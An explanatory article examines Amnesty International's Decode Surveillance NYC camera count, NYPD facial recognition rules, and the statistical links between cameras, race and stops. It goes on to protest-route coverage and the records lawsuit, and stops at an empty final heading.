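# Decode Surveillance NYC: Amnesty International's map of New York's street cameras and police facial recognition

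## What was Decode Surveillance NYC, and how did volunteers count the cameras?

In 2021 the human rights organisation Amnesty International asked volunteers for its Decode Surveillance NYC project to look for surveillance cameras in Google Street View images of New York City's intersections. More than 7,000 people took part and found about 25,500 cameras. Amnesty published the results on a website, *Inside the NYPD's Surveillance Machine*, where it argues that police facial recognition threatens Black and brown New Yorkers and protesters in particular, and that the city should ban it.

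### From a street camera to a police lead

Facial recognition software compares a picture of a face with stored photographs and returns possible matches. The New York City Police Department (NYPD) has used it since 2011. The NYPD's current rules are in *Facial Recognition* (2026), a policy it must publish under a city law, the POST Act.

A search begins when an investigator submits a picture of an unknown person, perhaps a still from a security video, with a case or complaint number. A specialist checks that the purpose is one of the six the policy allows, the first of which is to identify a person whom police have a basis to believe has committed, is committing or is about to commit a crime. The specialist may crop the picture, called the probe image, rotate it or correct its brightness before running the search. The software compares it with the department's photo repository, which holds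 arrest and parole photographs but none from sealed arrests, and returns a pool of candidates. The specialist compares each candidate with the probe image by eye, including ears, hairline and scars. Other specialists review the choice, and a supervisor approves or rejects it. The investigator receives a "possible match report", which under the policy is only a lead and does not by itself justify a stop, an arrest or a search warrant.

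The department says that it does not run facial recognition on live video, and that its street cameras, drones and body-worn cameras cannot do so. It also says it does not use the technology "to monitor and identify people in crowds or political rallies". Read strictly, that rules out scanning a crowd but not searching with a still of one marcher whom police suspect of a crime. The department's account of its own conduct differs from Amnesty International's. In a June 2021 press release, Amnesty described a comparison with millions of faces, many scraped from sources such as social media. The 2026 policy allows a search outside the repository only if three senior officials approve it for a specific case.

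Some probe images can come from the department's own street cameras. The most recognisable are Argus cameras, which police mount on street poles, usually as domes that can turn and zoom. At a City Council hearing in May 2025, police officials said each box costs about $45,000 and holds two cameras, according to the transcript in citymeetings.nyc's *Council Member Salaam inquires about Argus cameras funding and placement* (2025). Police analysts use crime data to recommend sites, but the police commissioner, Jessica Tisch, told the hearing that the choice of precinct generally depends on which council member has provided the money.

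Officers watch the feeds through the Domain Awareness System, which began as a counterterrorism project. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the Information System Controls of the Domain Awareness System* dates the development contract to 2007. According to the NYPD policy *Domain Awareness System* (2026), the system now combines video, licence plate readers, gunshot sensors, 911 calls and arrest records. The policy names Vexcel Corporation as the manufacturer, while Amnesty says Microsoft developed the system. Amnesty put the number of camera feeds, public and private, at about 20,000. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (S.T.O.P., 2026), a New York privacy group, says there are tens of thousands.

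Under the NYPD's *Closed Circuit Television Systems* (2026), police can watch a private camera's feed only after its owner grants access, and they cannot steer the camera. The recorders overwrite video after 30 days unless somebody asks to keep it. Neither the cameras nor the Domain Awareness System can perform facial recognition. But under a footnote to the camera policy, a still from the video "may be used as a probe image", and Amnesty's case depends on this connection between the cameras and facial recognition.

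A person within range of such a camera is therefore exposed to facial recognition, because police could use the footage as a probe image. A search can happen only if police have a case, secure the footage in time, and find a face sharp enough to compare. Robert Boyce, a former NYPD chief of detectives, told El-Bawab and Alfonseca (2022), in *More facial recognition technology reported in non-white areas of NYC*, that faces in camera footage are often not sharp enough and that pictures from social media tend to work better. Searches are also rare compared with the number of people who pass a camera. Vice's *NYPD's Sprawling Facial Recognition System Now Has More Than 15,000 Cameras* reports a little over 22,000 searches between October 2016 and October 2019, in a city of eight million.

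Both sides have blurred this difference. "The facial recognition tools are not attached to those cameras," a deputy police commissioner, John Miller, told El-Bawab and Alfonseca. That fairly describes how the cameras are connected, but Amnesty was concerned about what police can do with the footage afterwards. Amnesty announced the final results in *New Research Finds Facial Recognition Technology Is Reinforcing Racist Stop-and-Frisk Policing* (2022), promising that visitors to its website could "track how much FRT [facial recognition technology] is used" between tourist attractions, although the project only measured where cameras were.

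### Why Amnesty counted cameras

In September 2020, Amnesty's American branch asked the NYPD for records on facial recognition to learn how the police used it. The department refused, saying that finding them would be like "looking for a needle in a haystack", as the project team recalls in Amnesty International's *How We Enrolled Seven Thousand Volunteers to Generate Data* (2021). It also rejected the appeals, and Amnesty later sued. Meanwhile Matt Mahmoudi, an Amnesty researcher, took the problem to Amnesty Decoders, a programme that splits large research jobs into small tasks for online volunteers. Facial recognition software can work on footage from a camera of any age, so the team, which could not trace the police's searches, set out to map the cameras that might supply footage for them.

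Before Amnesty's project, people had counted New York's cameras on foot. In 1998 the New York Civil Liberties Union found 2,397 visible from street level in Manhattan. It surveyed part of the borough again in 2005, and *Who's Watching?* (Siegel, Perry and Gram, 2006) reported 4,176 cameras below Fourteenth Street, up from 769 in 1998. College interns with clipboards did much of the walking. "As many as we find, we miss so many more," one of them told The Spokesman-Review. With Street View, Amnesty could attempt a count across all five boroughs using volunteers who had never been there.

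Accounts of the start date conflict. Amnesty's June press release gives 4 May 2021, while El-Bawab and Alfonseca report that data collection ran from 14 April to 25 June. The earlier date fits better with a volunteer moderator's memoir, *It became a space for peer-to-peer learning, friendship, and conversation* (Caferri, 2021). It describes a ten-week project that opened in April and drew people from 153 countries. Julien Cornebise of University College London and Swetha Pillai analysed the counts, and Damon Wischik, an independent data scientist, compared them with police stops and census figures. BetaNYC, a civic technology group, was the project's partner.

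### The method, step by step

Amnesty International's *Decode Surveillance NYC Methodology* (2022) describes the full procedure. No complete list of intersections existed, so the team first built one from OpenStreetMap, a free online map, and removed duplicates and stray points by hand. It left out expressways, where traffic cameras sit too high to capture a usable image of a face. The team looked only at intersections partly to limit costs, since Amnesty had to pay Google for the images. Corners also give a view down several streets, which makes them likely places for a camera. As a result, the count missed most cameras in the middle of a block.

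For each intersection, the platform fetched the nearest outdoor Street View panorama within 13 metres. It fixed that choice when the first decoder (Amnesty's word for a volunteer) opened the task, so later decoders saw the same image. Three decoders examined each intersection. They could turn, look up and zoom, and they clicked on every camera they saw. They were told in the tutorial not to tag anything they were unsure of. A pilot with 15 volunteers had shown that answers varied too much to rely on one person, and that using more than three per intersection might leave part of the city unfinished. Decoders could discuss hard cases on the forum only after submitting an answer, which kept the counts independent.

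Amnesty also wanted to know who owned each camera, which a photograph seldom shows. So decoders recorded whether the camera was attached to a streetlight, traffic signal or pole, to a building, or to something else. The team treated the first group as public, meaning probably government-owned, and assumed that cameras on buildings were private. Decoders also noted the type of each public camera, because a dome on a pole was likely to be an Argus camera. The team had considered asking for public cameras alone, but in user tests most people also tagged those on buildings, however the team worded the instruction.

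What a camera is attached to is only a rough guide to who owns it. The city's Department of Transportation also puts dome cameras on poles, to watch traffic. In an early analysis of the data, Amnesty International listed the 12 publicly owned devices that staff could find around one site on the Lower East Side. All were dome or pan-tilt-zoom cameras. Four were Argus boxes, seven were traffic cameras and one had no known owner. One site can't represent the whole city, but it shows that a dome camera on a pole is not necessarily a police camera.

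The three decoders at a corner did not always agree, so Amnesty used the median, or middle value, of their counts. If two decoders saw one camera and the third tagged four after mistaking lamps and sensors for cameras, the mean would be 2 but the median would be 1. The team chose the median because a count can be far too high but never lower than zero, so mistakes tend to push the mean upward. However, if only one decoder spots a real camera, the counts are 0, 0 and 1, and the total omits it.

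Split votes of that kind were common. In Manhattan, Brooklyn and the Bronx, all three decoders gave the same number of public cameras at about 75 percent of 18,641 intersections. Amnesty took this as a very good sign, but it is less impressive than it sounds because most intersections have no public camera, and three people can easily agree on a count of zero. The decoders disagreed at the other quarter, some 4,660 intersections, yet only 2,442 intersections in the whole city have a public camera by the median rule. At 2,000 or more intersections, then, one decoder must have tagged a public camera where the other two counted none. Some of these decoders had mistaken a lamp for a camera, while others may have spotted a real camera that their colleagues missed.

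### The totals, and what the press made of them

In June 2021, before volunteers had finished Queens and Staten Island, Amnesty published an interim count of 15,280 cameras, with 8,220 in Brooklyn, 3,590 in Manhattan and 3,470 in the Bronx. The final data cover 43,406 intersections, about a third of which (14,100) had at least one camera. Volunteers found 22,133 cameras on buildings, 3,317 on street furniture and 86 on something else. Of those on street furniture, 2,266 were domes, the group most likely to belong to the police or the Department of Transportation.

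| Borough | All cameras | Public cameras | Public share | Cameras per intersection | Public cameras per intersection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan | 3,948 | 724 | 18% | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| Brooklyn | 9,232 | 871 | 9% | 0.89 | 0.08 |
| The Bronx | 3,737 | 456 | 12% | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| Queens | 7,580 | 1,088 | 14% | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Staten Island | 1,035 | 178 | 17% | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| City | 25,532 | 3,317 | 13% | 0.59 | 0.08 |

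The borough figures add up to 25,532 and the figures by attachment to 25,536, a trivial difference that Amnesty does not explain. Which borough ranks first depends on the measure. Brooklyn has the most cameras overall, Queens has the most public ones, and Manhattan has more than twice as many public cameras per intersection as any other borough.

Several news outlets described all of these as police cameras. Vice's headline said the NYPD's facial recognition system had more than 15,000 of them, although the article mentioned private owners. The full headline of *How Thousands of Volunteers & Amnesty International Mapped New York*, from the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN), included the phrase "15,000 Police Surveillance Cameras". ID Tech Wire, a trade publication, presented the 25,500 as the scope of the department's surveillance network. In fact, 87 percent of the cameras were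 on buildings, and only about one in eleven fits the description of an Argus camera. Amnesty contributed to the confusion with its own June headline, "NYPD can use more than 15,000 cameras to track people". That headline is defensible as a statement about exposure, because police can obtain video from private owners. Nobody outside the department knows how many of those owners have ever given police access.

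### How many cameras did the volunteers miss?

Amnesty tested the counts at 104 intersections. It sorted intersections into eight groups by the median number of public cameras (0, 1 or 2) and how much the volunteers had disagreed, then drew 13 from each group. Three experts, chosen from the most active volunteers, recounted the cameras, and the project lead resolved their disagreements. The statisticians then weighted each intersection by how common its group was in the city, and resampled the 104 repeatedly to see how much the estimate might vary.

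The decoders found between 23 and 100 percent of the public cameras that the experts found, and between 24 and 46 percent of those on buildings. Both ranges are 95 percent intervals. The decoders counted 22,133 cameras on buildings at the city's intersections, so by these rates the real number would be between about 48,000 and 92,000. For public cameras, the same calculation gives a range of 3,317 to about 14,400. Amnesty chose the sample of intersections with public cameras in mind, not cameras on buildings. The experts, like the decoders, used Street View, so they could not count cameras that its images did not show.

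Amnesty published the uncorrected totals. It wanted a study that outsiders could audit easily, and any multiplier would have led to arguments about which one to use. It also had no sound measure of the total's uncertainty. The team had tried to get one by randomly drawing three counts, with replacement, from the three at each corner, taking their median and adding up the medians. The published total fell below the entire resulting interval. This can happen because a corner with counts of 0, 0 and 1 has a true median of 0, but the random draw picks the 1 at least twice in 7 cases out of 27, which makes the median 1. Corners with counts of 0, 1 and 1 have the opposite effect, but if there are fewer of them, the total rises. The team dropped the method rather than use it to inflate the number.

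Other researchers did correct for missed cameras. Sheng, Yao and Goel (2021), in *Surveilling Surveillance*, ran a computer vision model over 100,000 Street View images in each of 16 cities, including New York, and had people check its detections. They estimated a city's total as *n* / (*c* × *r*), where *n* is the number of confirmed cameras, *c* is the share of the road network that the images cover, and *r* is the model's recall, the share of visible cameras that it detects. Recall was 0.63. By their figures, the New York images cover about 9 percent of the network, so each confirmed camera represents roughly 18 in the city. But they measured recall on images from San Francisco, so the New York estimate would be off if the model's recall is different there. Given this uncertainty, Amnesty's choice to report an uncorrected minimum seems sensible, though it could have printed the corrected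 range next to the headline number.

For comparisons between neighbourhoods, the size of the undercount matters less than whether it is consistent across them. Decoders disagreed more at corners with more cameras, which suggests that they also missed more cameras there. 104 intersections are too few to test this district by district.

### A map of 2019

The project ran in 2021, but 82 percent of the panoramas dated from 2019, and the oldest from 2007. The city has added cameras since. Tisch told the council in May 2025 that an expired contract had delayed Argus installations, but that a new contract was in place and she expected many more boxes that year than the year before. Salinas (2025) reported in *$1M invested in new NYPD Argus cameras to boost safety* that politicians in the northeast Bronx announced $1 million in December 2025 for Argus cameras in a single precinct. At $45,000 a box,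 that would buy about 22 boxes, or 44 cameras. The decoders had counted 456 public cameras of every kind in the whole borough.

A new count would probably find more cameras, but it would miss the growth in police access to existing ones, because a camera looks the same in Street View after the police connect to it. Groz (2025), in *Five Unanswered Questions About Eric Adams's Expanded Surveillance at NYC Public Housing*, reports that the police have been using a city broadband programme to connect existing cameras at public housing developments to the Domain Awareness System, so that officers can watch them live without asking the housing authority.

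## Are Black and brown neighbourhoods more exposed?

In February 2022, Amnesty International wrote on its website that New Yorkers are likely to be more exposed to facial recognition if they live where police more often use stop-and-frisk, the practice of stopping people on suspicion and sometimes searching them. It also found that in the Bronx, Brooklyn and Queens, the concentration of cameras rises with the proportion of nonwhite residents. In a press release, *New York City, USA*, Amnesty went further and described the technology as "especially trained on" areas with more nonwhite residents.

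The statistics behind these findings are more mixed than the announcements suggested. Both analyses cover only the 3,317 public cameras, although Amnesty announced the results alongside the total of 25,500. Areas with more Black and Hispanic residents are somewhat more likely to have high camera coverage outside Manhattan, but much less likely to in Manhattan. The link between cameras and police stops is firmer and holds in all five boroughs.

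### The 577 cameras of East New York

Amnesty International had drawn attention to race before anyone ran these analyses. Its *Surveillance city* (2021), the press release on the interim count, named East New York in Brooklyn as the most surveilled neighbourhood in the three boroughs covered by then. The neighbourhood had 577 cameras, and its population was 54.4 percent Black, 30 percent Hispanic and 8.4 percent white.

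The 577 is a raw total of public and private cameras. A large neighbourhood has more intersections, and so more cameras, without necessarily being more closely watched, as Amnesty International explained in its early analysis that November. Its map therefore showed cameras per intersection, but the press release gave no such rate for East New York. Even a rate for one neighbourhood would be little evidence about the city as a whole.

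### Race, borough by borough

For the final results, Damon Wischik compared the cameras with census figures for 2,102 tracts, small areas used for population statistics. He left out tracts with 250 residents or fewer, to exclude places such as parks. Amnesty International's methodology report includes his code and most of its output, so readers can check the work.

Wischik calculated a nonwhite fraction for each tract by dividing the number of Black and Hispanic residents by the number of Black, Hispanic and white residents. This leaves out Asian residents, so a tract with 100 Black, 100 white and 800 Asian residents would score 0.5, the same as one split evenly between Black and white people.

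Wischik measured surveillance in "effective cameras" per 1,000 residents. He assumed that each public camera has a range of 120 metres, then divided the area of the tract within range of at least one camera by the area one camera covers. Two cameras on the same pole therefore count as one. Many tracts had no coverage and a few had a great deal, which ruled out fitting an ordinary straight line, so he sorted the tracts into high and low surveillance. The cut-off in the code is 0.2 effective cameras per 1,000 residents (the text says 0.18), which is close to the median. This is low enough that a tract of 4,000 people reaches it with coverage equal to 0.8 of the area one camera covers.

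He then used logistic regression, which relates the chance *p* that a tract has high surveillance to its nonwhite fraction:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α + β × nonwhite fraction

Each borough has its own α and β. A positive β means the chance of high surveillance rises with the nonwhite fraction. The p-value is the probability of a β at least this far from zero if there were no real relationship, and researchers conventionally call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. The predicted chances in the table follow from the printed coefficients.

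| Borough | β | p-value | Chance of high surveillance at nonwhite fraction 0 | At fraction 1 | β with income included | p-value with income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Bronx | 1.30 | 0.053 | 17% | 42% | 1.27 | 0.070 |
| Brooklyn | 0.50 | 0.027 | 36% | 48% | 0.44 | 0.065 |
| Queens | 0.70 | 0.015 | 47% | 64% | 0.67 | 0.021 |
| Staten Island | 1.67 | 0.082 | 42% | 79% | 1.41 | 0.151 |
| Manhattan | −1.79 | below 0.001 | 58% | 19% | −2.04 | below 0.001 |

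Amnesty's published claim includes the Bronx, where the result narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, and leaves out Staten Island, where it misses by a little more. The individual borough results are fragile, because a strict correction for testing five boroughs would require a p-value below 0.01, and only Manhattan's is that low.

Still, the other four slopes are all positive. Their average, weighted towards the more precise ones, is 0.66 with a standard error of 0.17, which chance would rarely produce. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger, because the model treats tracts as independent even though neighbouring tracts resemble each other and can share a camera. I would be surprised if the association outside Manhattan were pure noise.

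However, Wischik called the association "a small signal" in a code comment. Borough and racial mix together reduce the model's deviance, a measure of misfit, by only about 3 percent, so whether a tract has a camera depends mostly on other factors.

Median income is one possible confounder, since poorer tracts tend to have more Black and Hispanic residents. When the model includes income, Queens is the only one of the four boroughs with positive slopes whose p-value stays below 0.05. The slopes shrink only a little, though, and income has no significant relationship of its own with cameras (p = 0.33). Amnesty acknowledges "some degree of confounding", which seems fair.

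Manhattan is harder to set aside. Amnesty calls it a special case because it is a transport hub full of people who live elsewhere, and police may place cameras according to how many people are present rather than how many live there. The data give this some support: nine of the ten most surveilled tracts, by cameras per resident, had fewer than 1,500 residents, and the top tract, in Brooklyn, had 283. But Amnesty did not test the explanation. If it is right, it also applies to busy parts of Brooklyn and Queens, and dividing by the number of people present instead of residents could change the slopes there too.

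Amnesty's website names the three boroughs that fit the claim but does not mention that Manhattan shows the opposite pattern. Press coverage also left this out. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Oppressive Surveillance You’ll Face If You Protest in NYC* reported greater exposure in nonwhite neighbourhoods and illustrated this with an activist's remark about surveillance in Harlem, which is in Manhattan.

### Cameras and police stops

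Police recorded 13,459 stops in 2019. Black people made up 59 percent of those stopped, in a city where, by the census figures that El-Bawab and Alfonseca cite, they are 24.3 percent of residents. To see whether stops were more common near cameras, Wischik used a Poisson regression, a standard model for counts. The expected number of stops in a tract is its population in thousands multiplied by a rate λ, where

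log λ = α + β × surveillance level + γ × nonwhite fraction

Here the surveillance level includes cameras up to 200 metres outside the tract, because residents do not stay within its boundaries. Both β and γ were positive and significant in every borough in both 2019 and 2020. Higher surveillance is therefore associated with more stops, even among tracts with the same racial mix.

In a simpler model of the four boroughs outside Manhattan, police made about 0.5 stops per 1,000 residents in 2019 in mostly white tracts without camera coverage, and about 1.4 in mostly Black and Hispanic tracts without coverage. Each additional effective camera per 1,000 residents was associated with about 0.5 more stops, and the increase was similar in both kinds of tract.

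The size of the camera effect in the main model is less clear, because the methodology report contradicts itself. Its text gives β for Queens as 0.02, but a closely related model, whose output is printed in full, gives 0.204. One more effective camera per 1,000 residents would go with 2 percent more stops under the first figure and about 23 percent more under the second. The printed model has two extra terms, but neither is significant, so a misplaced decimal point is a more likely explanation for the tenfold gap.

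The Queens result is also less certain than its printed standard error implies. A Poisson model assumes that the variance of the counts equals their mean. When that holds, the residual deviance, a measure of how far the counts differ from the model's predictions, should roughly equal the degrees of freedom. In Queens it was 2,037 on 636 degrees of freedom, about 3.2 times the expected value. The usual remedy is to multiply the standard errors by the square root of that ratio, about 1.8. The coefficient of 0.204 is still 3.2 times its corrected standard error, so the link between cameras and stops remains.

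Wischik also looked for signs that police behave differently where there are more cameras, and mostly found none. He counted people as innocent if police did not arrest them, issue them a summons or find a weapon. By that definition, 64 percent of the Black people and 62 percent of the white people stopped in 2019 were innocent, and the share did not change with the level of surveillance. Cameras also did not affect how overrepresented Black people were among those stopped. That overrepresentation is large everywhere. Outside Manhattan, the model predicts that Black people would make up about 30 percent of stops even in a tract with no Black residents.

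### Is it a "digital stop-and-frisk"?

Amnesty International researcher Matt Mahmoudi called pervasive facial recognition "effectively a digital stop-and-frisk". On its website, Amnesty argues that the correlation between cameras and stops reveals a kind of "digital frisking". The cameras remain after a physical stop ends, so people in the same neighbourhoods are still exposed every time they go out.

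The comparison with stop-and-frisk is partly fair. Like most stops, the cameras mainly affect people who have done nothing wrong, and they record without any suspicion. But an officer chooses whom to frisk, whereas a camera records whoever passes. The comparable act would be a facial recognition search, and Amnesty had no data on where the people in those searches lived or where police got their pictures. Amnesty's headline that the technology was "reinforcing" stop-and-frisk also implies that one affects the other, which a single snapshot of cameras and stops cannot establish.

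A more ordinary explanation is that cameras and stops are both more common where there is more crime or more people. Neither regression includes crime rates or foot traffic. Police analysts use crime data when they recommend camera sites, and officers make stops where people report crimes. Wischik's breakdown by suspected crime fits this explanation. He found the link with cameras only for stops over assault, weapons possession, robbery and larceny, which made up 71 percent of the total. Robbery and larceny, at least, are more likely in crowded places.

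The police department also cited crime in its reply. Deputy commissioner John Miller told El-Bawab and Alfonseca that victims of violent crime in the city are "overwhelmingly" people of color, who "not only deserve but demand" that police respond. He said that stops had fallen by more than 90 percent and that officers based the remaining ones on descriptions from victims, who mostly came from the same community. He accused Amnesty of cherry-picking its data.

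He had a point about Manhattan. The rest of his answer defends the pattern but does not dispute it. Residents who have committed no crime are just as exposed whether police put cameras in Black neighbourhoods because of crime there or out of prejudice. Crime matters much more to Amnesty's further claim that the system is discriminatory, but the regressions cannot separate crime from prejudice as explanations. The fall in stops does not show who is still being stopped.

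### Errors in the camera counts and the stop records

The volunteers' undercount affects this analysis less than it might, because missing a second camera on a pole hardly changes the area covered. But missing the only camera in a tract could move that tract from high to low surveillance. If this happened equally often everywhere, it would tend to flatten the slopes, but if parked trucks, trees or old images hid more cameras in some districts than in others, it could bias the slopes in either direction. Traffic cameras also count as public, so a tract can rank as highly surveilled simply because a busy road runs through it.

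The stop records are also incomplete, because they depend on officers filing reports. The court-appointed NYPD Monitor, whose team checks those reports against body-camera video, estimated in October 2026 that police had not properly reported more than 5,500 stops in 2025, or 18 percent. Compliance was as low as 60 percent in 2022. Amnesty used earlier records, from 2019 and 2020. If officers left out a similar share of stops in every neighbourhood, the totals are too low but the slopes are unaffected. If they left out more in heavily policed neighbourhoods, the true link with cameras could be stronger than Amnesty found.

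The monitor's estimate also implies that police recorded roughly 25,000 stops in 2025, nearly twice the 2019 total. Stops may now be distributed differently across the city than when Amnesty compared them with camera locations.

### What other counts found

Other maps of New York's cameras do not all resemble Amnesty's. S.T.O.P.'s *2021 NYC Hikvision Camera Census* (2021) used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, to find 16,692 cameras made by the Chinese company Hikvision. The postal district covering Rockefeller Center in Manhattan had 1,972, about five times as many as any other. The next highest were Sheepshead Bay in Brooklyn, the South Shore of Staten Island, and Midwood and Flatbush in Brooklyn. East New York was not in the top five. But the census covers only Hikvision cameras that are visible from the internet, so it is a poor guide to the poles that Amnesty analysed.

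The street-view study by Sheng and colleagues is closer in method to Amnesty's. They estimated that New York had about 10,100 cameras, and examined race by pooling their images from ten American cities. Cameras appeared in 0.38 percent of images from areas where half the residents belonged to a minority, compared with 0.2 percent where a tenth did. After they adjusted for zoning, the rate rose with the minority share of residents up to about 60 percent, then levelled off.

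In Sheng and colleagues' model, zoning mattered more than race. Moving from a residential to a mixed-use zone raised the chance of finding a camera in an image by about 0.6 percentage points, while moving from no minority residents to 60 percent raised it by about 0.2. Amnesty did not adjust for land use, and Sheng and colleagues did not adjust for crime. A coding error also led them to sample the oldest available images instead of the newest, so they withdrew their analysis of change over time.

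Three members of that team later worked with two sociologists on *Surveillance camera prevalence and racial diversity in ten US cities* (Dahir, Sheng and colleagues, 2025), which adjusted for reported crime, household income, home values, vacant housing and zoning. The researchers measured a neighbourhood's diversity with Shannon entropy, *H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*, where each *p* is one racial group's share of the residents. The score is zero if everyone belongs to the same group and highest if all groups are equal in size.

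Cameras were most common in diverse neighbourhoods, and were more strongly related to diversity than to crime. Neighbourhoods with a larger Black population had fewer cameras than otherwise comparable ones. Cameras also increased most where white residents moved into nonwhite areas. Dahir and colleagues take this as a sign that white householders use cameras to control their neighbours, but they are guessing at the motive, since they did not know who installed the cameras. They also warn against treating reported crime as a neutral control, because people report more of it in some neighbourhoods than in others.

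The result from Dahir and colleagues casts doubt on Amnesty's claim but does not refute it, because it pools ten cities and New York could differ from the rest. It also exposes a limit of Amnesty's model, in which the chance of high surveillance can only rise or only fall as the nonwhite fraction grows. If cameras in New York are most common in mixed neighbourhoods, that model would miss the peak. The two studies also count different things. Dahir and colleagues included every camera visible from the street, and in New York those are mostly cameras that landlords and shopkeepers chose to install on buildings.

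## What does the map show about the policing of protests?

Amnesty International made a separate claim about protesters, who may march far from the census tracts where they live. It said that people who joined the Black Lives Matter demonstrations of June 2020 at four well-known sites were within range of police cameras for all or nearly all of their walk. The claim depends on the maximum distance at which a camera can capture a face sharply enough for facial recognition. Amnesty had to estimate that distance because it had no technical specifications for the police department's Argus cameras.

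### How far away can a camera capture a usable face?

Amnesty International began with one Argus camera on the Lower East Side. Old Street View images showed it went up between November 2017 and June 2018, so the team assumed it resembled a commercial dome camera on sale in 2017. The model they chose had 4K resolution (3,840 pixels across) and 22x optical zoom. Vendors' documents suggested that facial recognition software needs a face at least 24 to 40 pixels wide, even in good conditions. Martyna Marciniak, an architectural designer, placed the assumed camera in a 3D model of the surrounding streets to estimate its range. The team also estimated the range of a lower-resolution HD camera.

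| Camera resolution | Range if a face must be 24 pixels wide | Range if a face must be 40 pixels wide |
|---|---|---|
| 4K | 200 m | 120 m |
| HD | 100 m | 60 m |

A face twice as far away is half as many pixels wide in the picture. The maximum distance is therefore proportional to *N* / *p*, where *N* is the width of the picture in pixels and *p* is the face width, also in pixels, that the software needs. The 4K figures fit this rule exactly. The HD figures fit only if the picture is 1,920 pixels wide, the usual width of full HD, although Amnesty gives the resolution as 1080 × 720. A picture 1,080 pixels wide would reduce the distances to about 56 and 34 metres.

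In June 2021 Amnesty's first heat map used a radius of 200 metres around each camera, and Vice reported that Argus cameras could cover "two city blocks". By February 2022 the published radius was 120 metres, or about one block, which shrinks the area around each camera by 64 percent. In its methodology report, Amnesty did not explain the change. But 120 metres is the range of the same 4K camera if the software needs 40 pixels instead of 24, so Amnesty most likely switched to the more cautious requirement.

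The 120-metre range assumes a 4K camera. It would be 60 metres if police had HD cameras, and could be longer if they have since bought better ones. Amnesty warned that small changes in the camera's specification could make a large difference.

A radius also doesn't show how much a camera can capture at once. If each face must be 40 pixels wide, a 4K picture has room for 96 faces side by side, which at roughly 15 centimetres per face is a strip of street about 14 metres wide. A circle drawn 120 metres from the camera is about 750 metres around, so at that distance the camera can capture usable faces along only about a fiftieth of the circle at once. Being "in range" therefore means that police could capture a person's face if they pointed the camera that way and zoomed in.

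### The walk to the protest

The main count covered only intersections, so Amnesty International also mapped the cameras between intersections at four protest sites. It then sampled walking routes to see how much of each was within 120 metres of a camera. Amnesty reports about 100 percent coverage on a walk between the West 4th Street subway station and Washington Square Park, about 95 percent at Barclays Center in Brooklyn, and 100 percent at Times Square and at City Hall, where protesters occupied the lawn from 23 to 30 June 2020.

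According to the website, these figures include only cameras that Amnesty identified as police Argus units. But in the February 2022 press release (copied in the AI Incident Database, an online archive of reports about harm from AI), Matt Mahmoudi referred to "publicly-owned CCTV cameras, mostly NYPD Argus cameras". The difference could matter because most of the public devices Amnesty found around its Lower East Side test site were traffic cameras.

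A shorter range might lower the percentages considerably, but Amnesty published no results for a range of 60 metres. On a straight street, a camera covers at most 240 metres of pavement with a range of 120 metres, and at most 120 metres with a range of 60. Halving the range would change little if police cameras stand close together along these routes, but it would open gaps if they stand a block or more apart.

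If the assumed range is right, anyone who walked these routes to the protests would almost certainly have come near a police camera. Most of the images dated from 2019, and the cameras in them were probably still in place the following June, so the age of the images is not much of a problem here. But protesters arrived from many directions, so one route per site can't show how exposed a typical marcher was. Amnesty also does not say how it chose its routes or how many it tried. The routes don't show that a camera was pointing at anyone, or that it could have captured a usable image of a face in a month when many marchers wore masks.

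Amnesty also says that protesters "experienced higher levels of exposure", but it offers no comparison with walks elsewhere in the city. Times Square and City Hall are obvious places for police cameras regardless of protests, so without a comparison, the analysis can't show that police put cameras there to watch protesters.

### Derrick Ingram and the Instagram photograph

Amnesty's main example of police using facial recognition against a protester is the case of Derrick Ingram, a co-founder of the activist group Warriors in the Garden. The Daily Dot reported that more than 50 officers went to his apartment on 7 August 2020 and that the standoff lasted six hours. Police accused him of damaging an officer's ear by shouting through a megaphone at a protest in June. In a letter about the case, Amnesty International (2020) argued that officers had ignored his rights to liberty and to know the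 reasons for an arrest.

Video from outside the apartment showed officers examining an "Informational Lead Report" from the department's Facial Identification Section. A police spokesperson then confirmed the use of facial recognition to Gothamist, which broke the story in *NYPD Used Facial Recognition Technology In Siege*. So police did use the technology while looking for a protester. The department's policy on crowds did not prevent this, because police suspected him of a crime.

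It is much less clear which picture police searched with. The lead report included a photograph that appeared to come from Ingram's Instagram account. The department said it compares "a still image from a surveillance video" with arrest photographs, but that is its general practice and may not describe this search. An article from The Verge in the AI Incident Database notes that the Instagram picture may not have been part of the search. Police could have searched with it or added it to the report after they had a name. If they searched with it, the search did not depend on a street camera. If they used video instead, nobody has said whose camera recorded it.

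In a statement quoted in The Hill's *NYPD used facial recognition software during investigation targeting Black Lives Matter activist*, the NYPD said it had never arrested anyone "solely on the basis of a computer match". When Amnesty released its first camera counts the following June, a police spokesperson told The Daily Dot that facial recognition was a "limited investigation tool".

### Five years of asking for records

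Amnesty's records request of 15 September 2020 covered the preceding six months, which included the protests, but it did not mention protests. According to the New York Supreme Court's decision in *Amnesty Intl. USA v New York City Police Dept* (2022), the request was mainly for contracts, policies and correspondence on facial recognition, drones and other surveillance tools. The police department refused it in January 2021, citing four legal exemptions. When Amnesty appealed, the department dropped all four and gave new reasons, including that a request for "all documents" was too vague.

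S.T.O.P. and the law firm Quinn Emanuel sued the police on Amnesty's behalf on 15 July 2021, according to S.T.O.P.'s *Amnesty International USA -against- New York City Police Department*. Nearly eight months later, the police released an amendment to a drone company's contract and some records of donations, and argued that this settled most of the case. They also said a search of their email for the relevant terms and suppliers had returned more than 30 million messages. The lawyers negotiated the number of documents down to about 2,700.

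On 29 July 2022, Judge Laurence Love granted part of Amnesty's petition. He wrote that the police appeared "to intentionally misinterpret" the request, which asked how the tools worked in practice as well as what the department had bought. He told Amnesty to submit a new request for the 2,700 documents, and ordered the police to release each one, redacted where necessary, or explain specifically why it was exempt.

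Amnesty International (2022) announced a broader victory, saying that the court had ordered the police to disclose thousands of records on how they procured and used facial recognition against Black Lives Matter protesters. It also said the ruling recognised that the department "broke the law". Love had not seen the list of documents and made no finding about their contents. Business Insider's *NYPD must release 2,700 documents on surveillance of Black Lives Matter activists* (2022) was closer to the order because its headline continued "or say why it can't".

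### What the groups found in the documents

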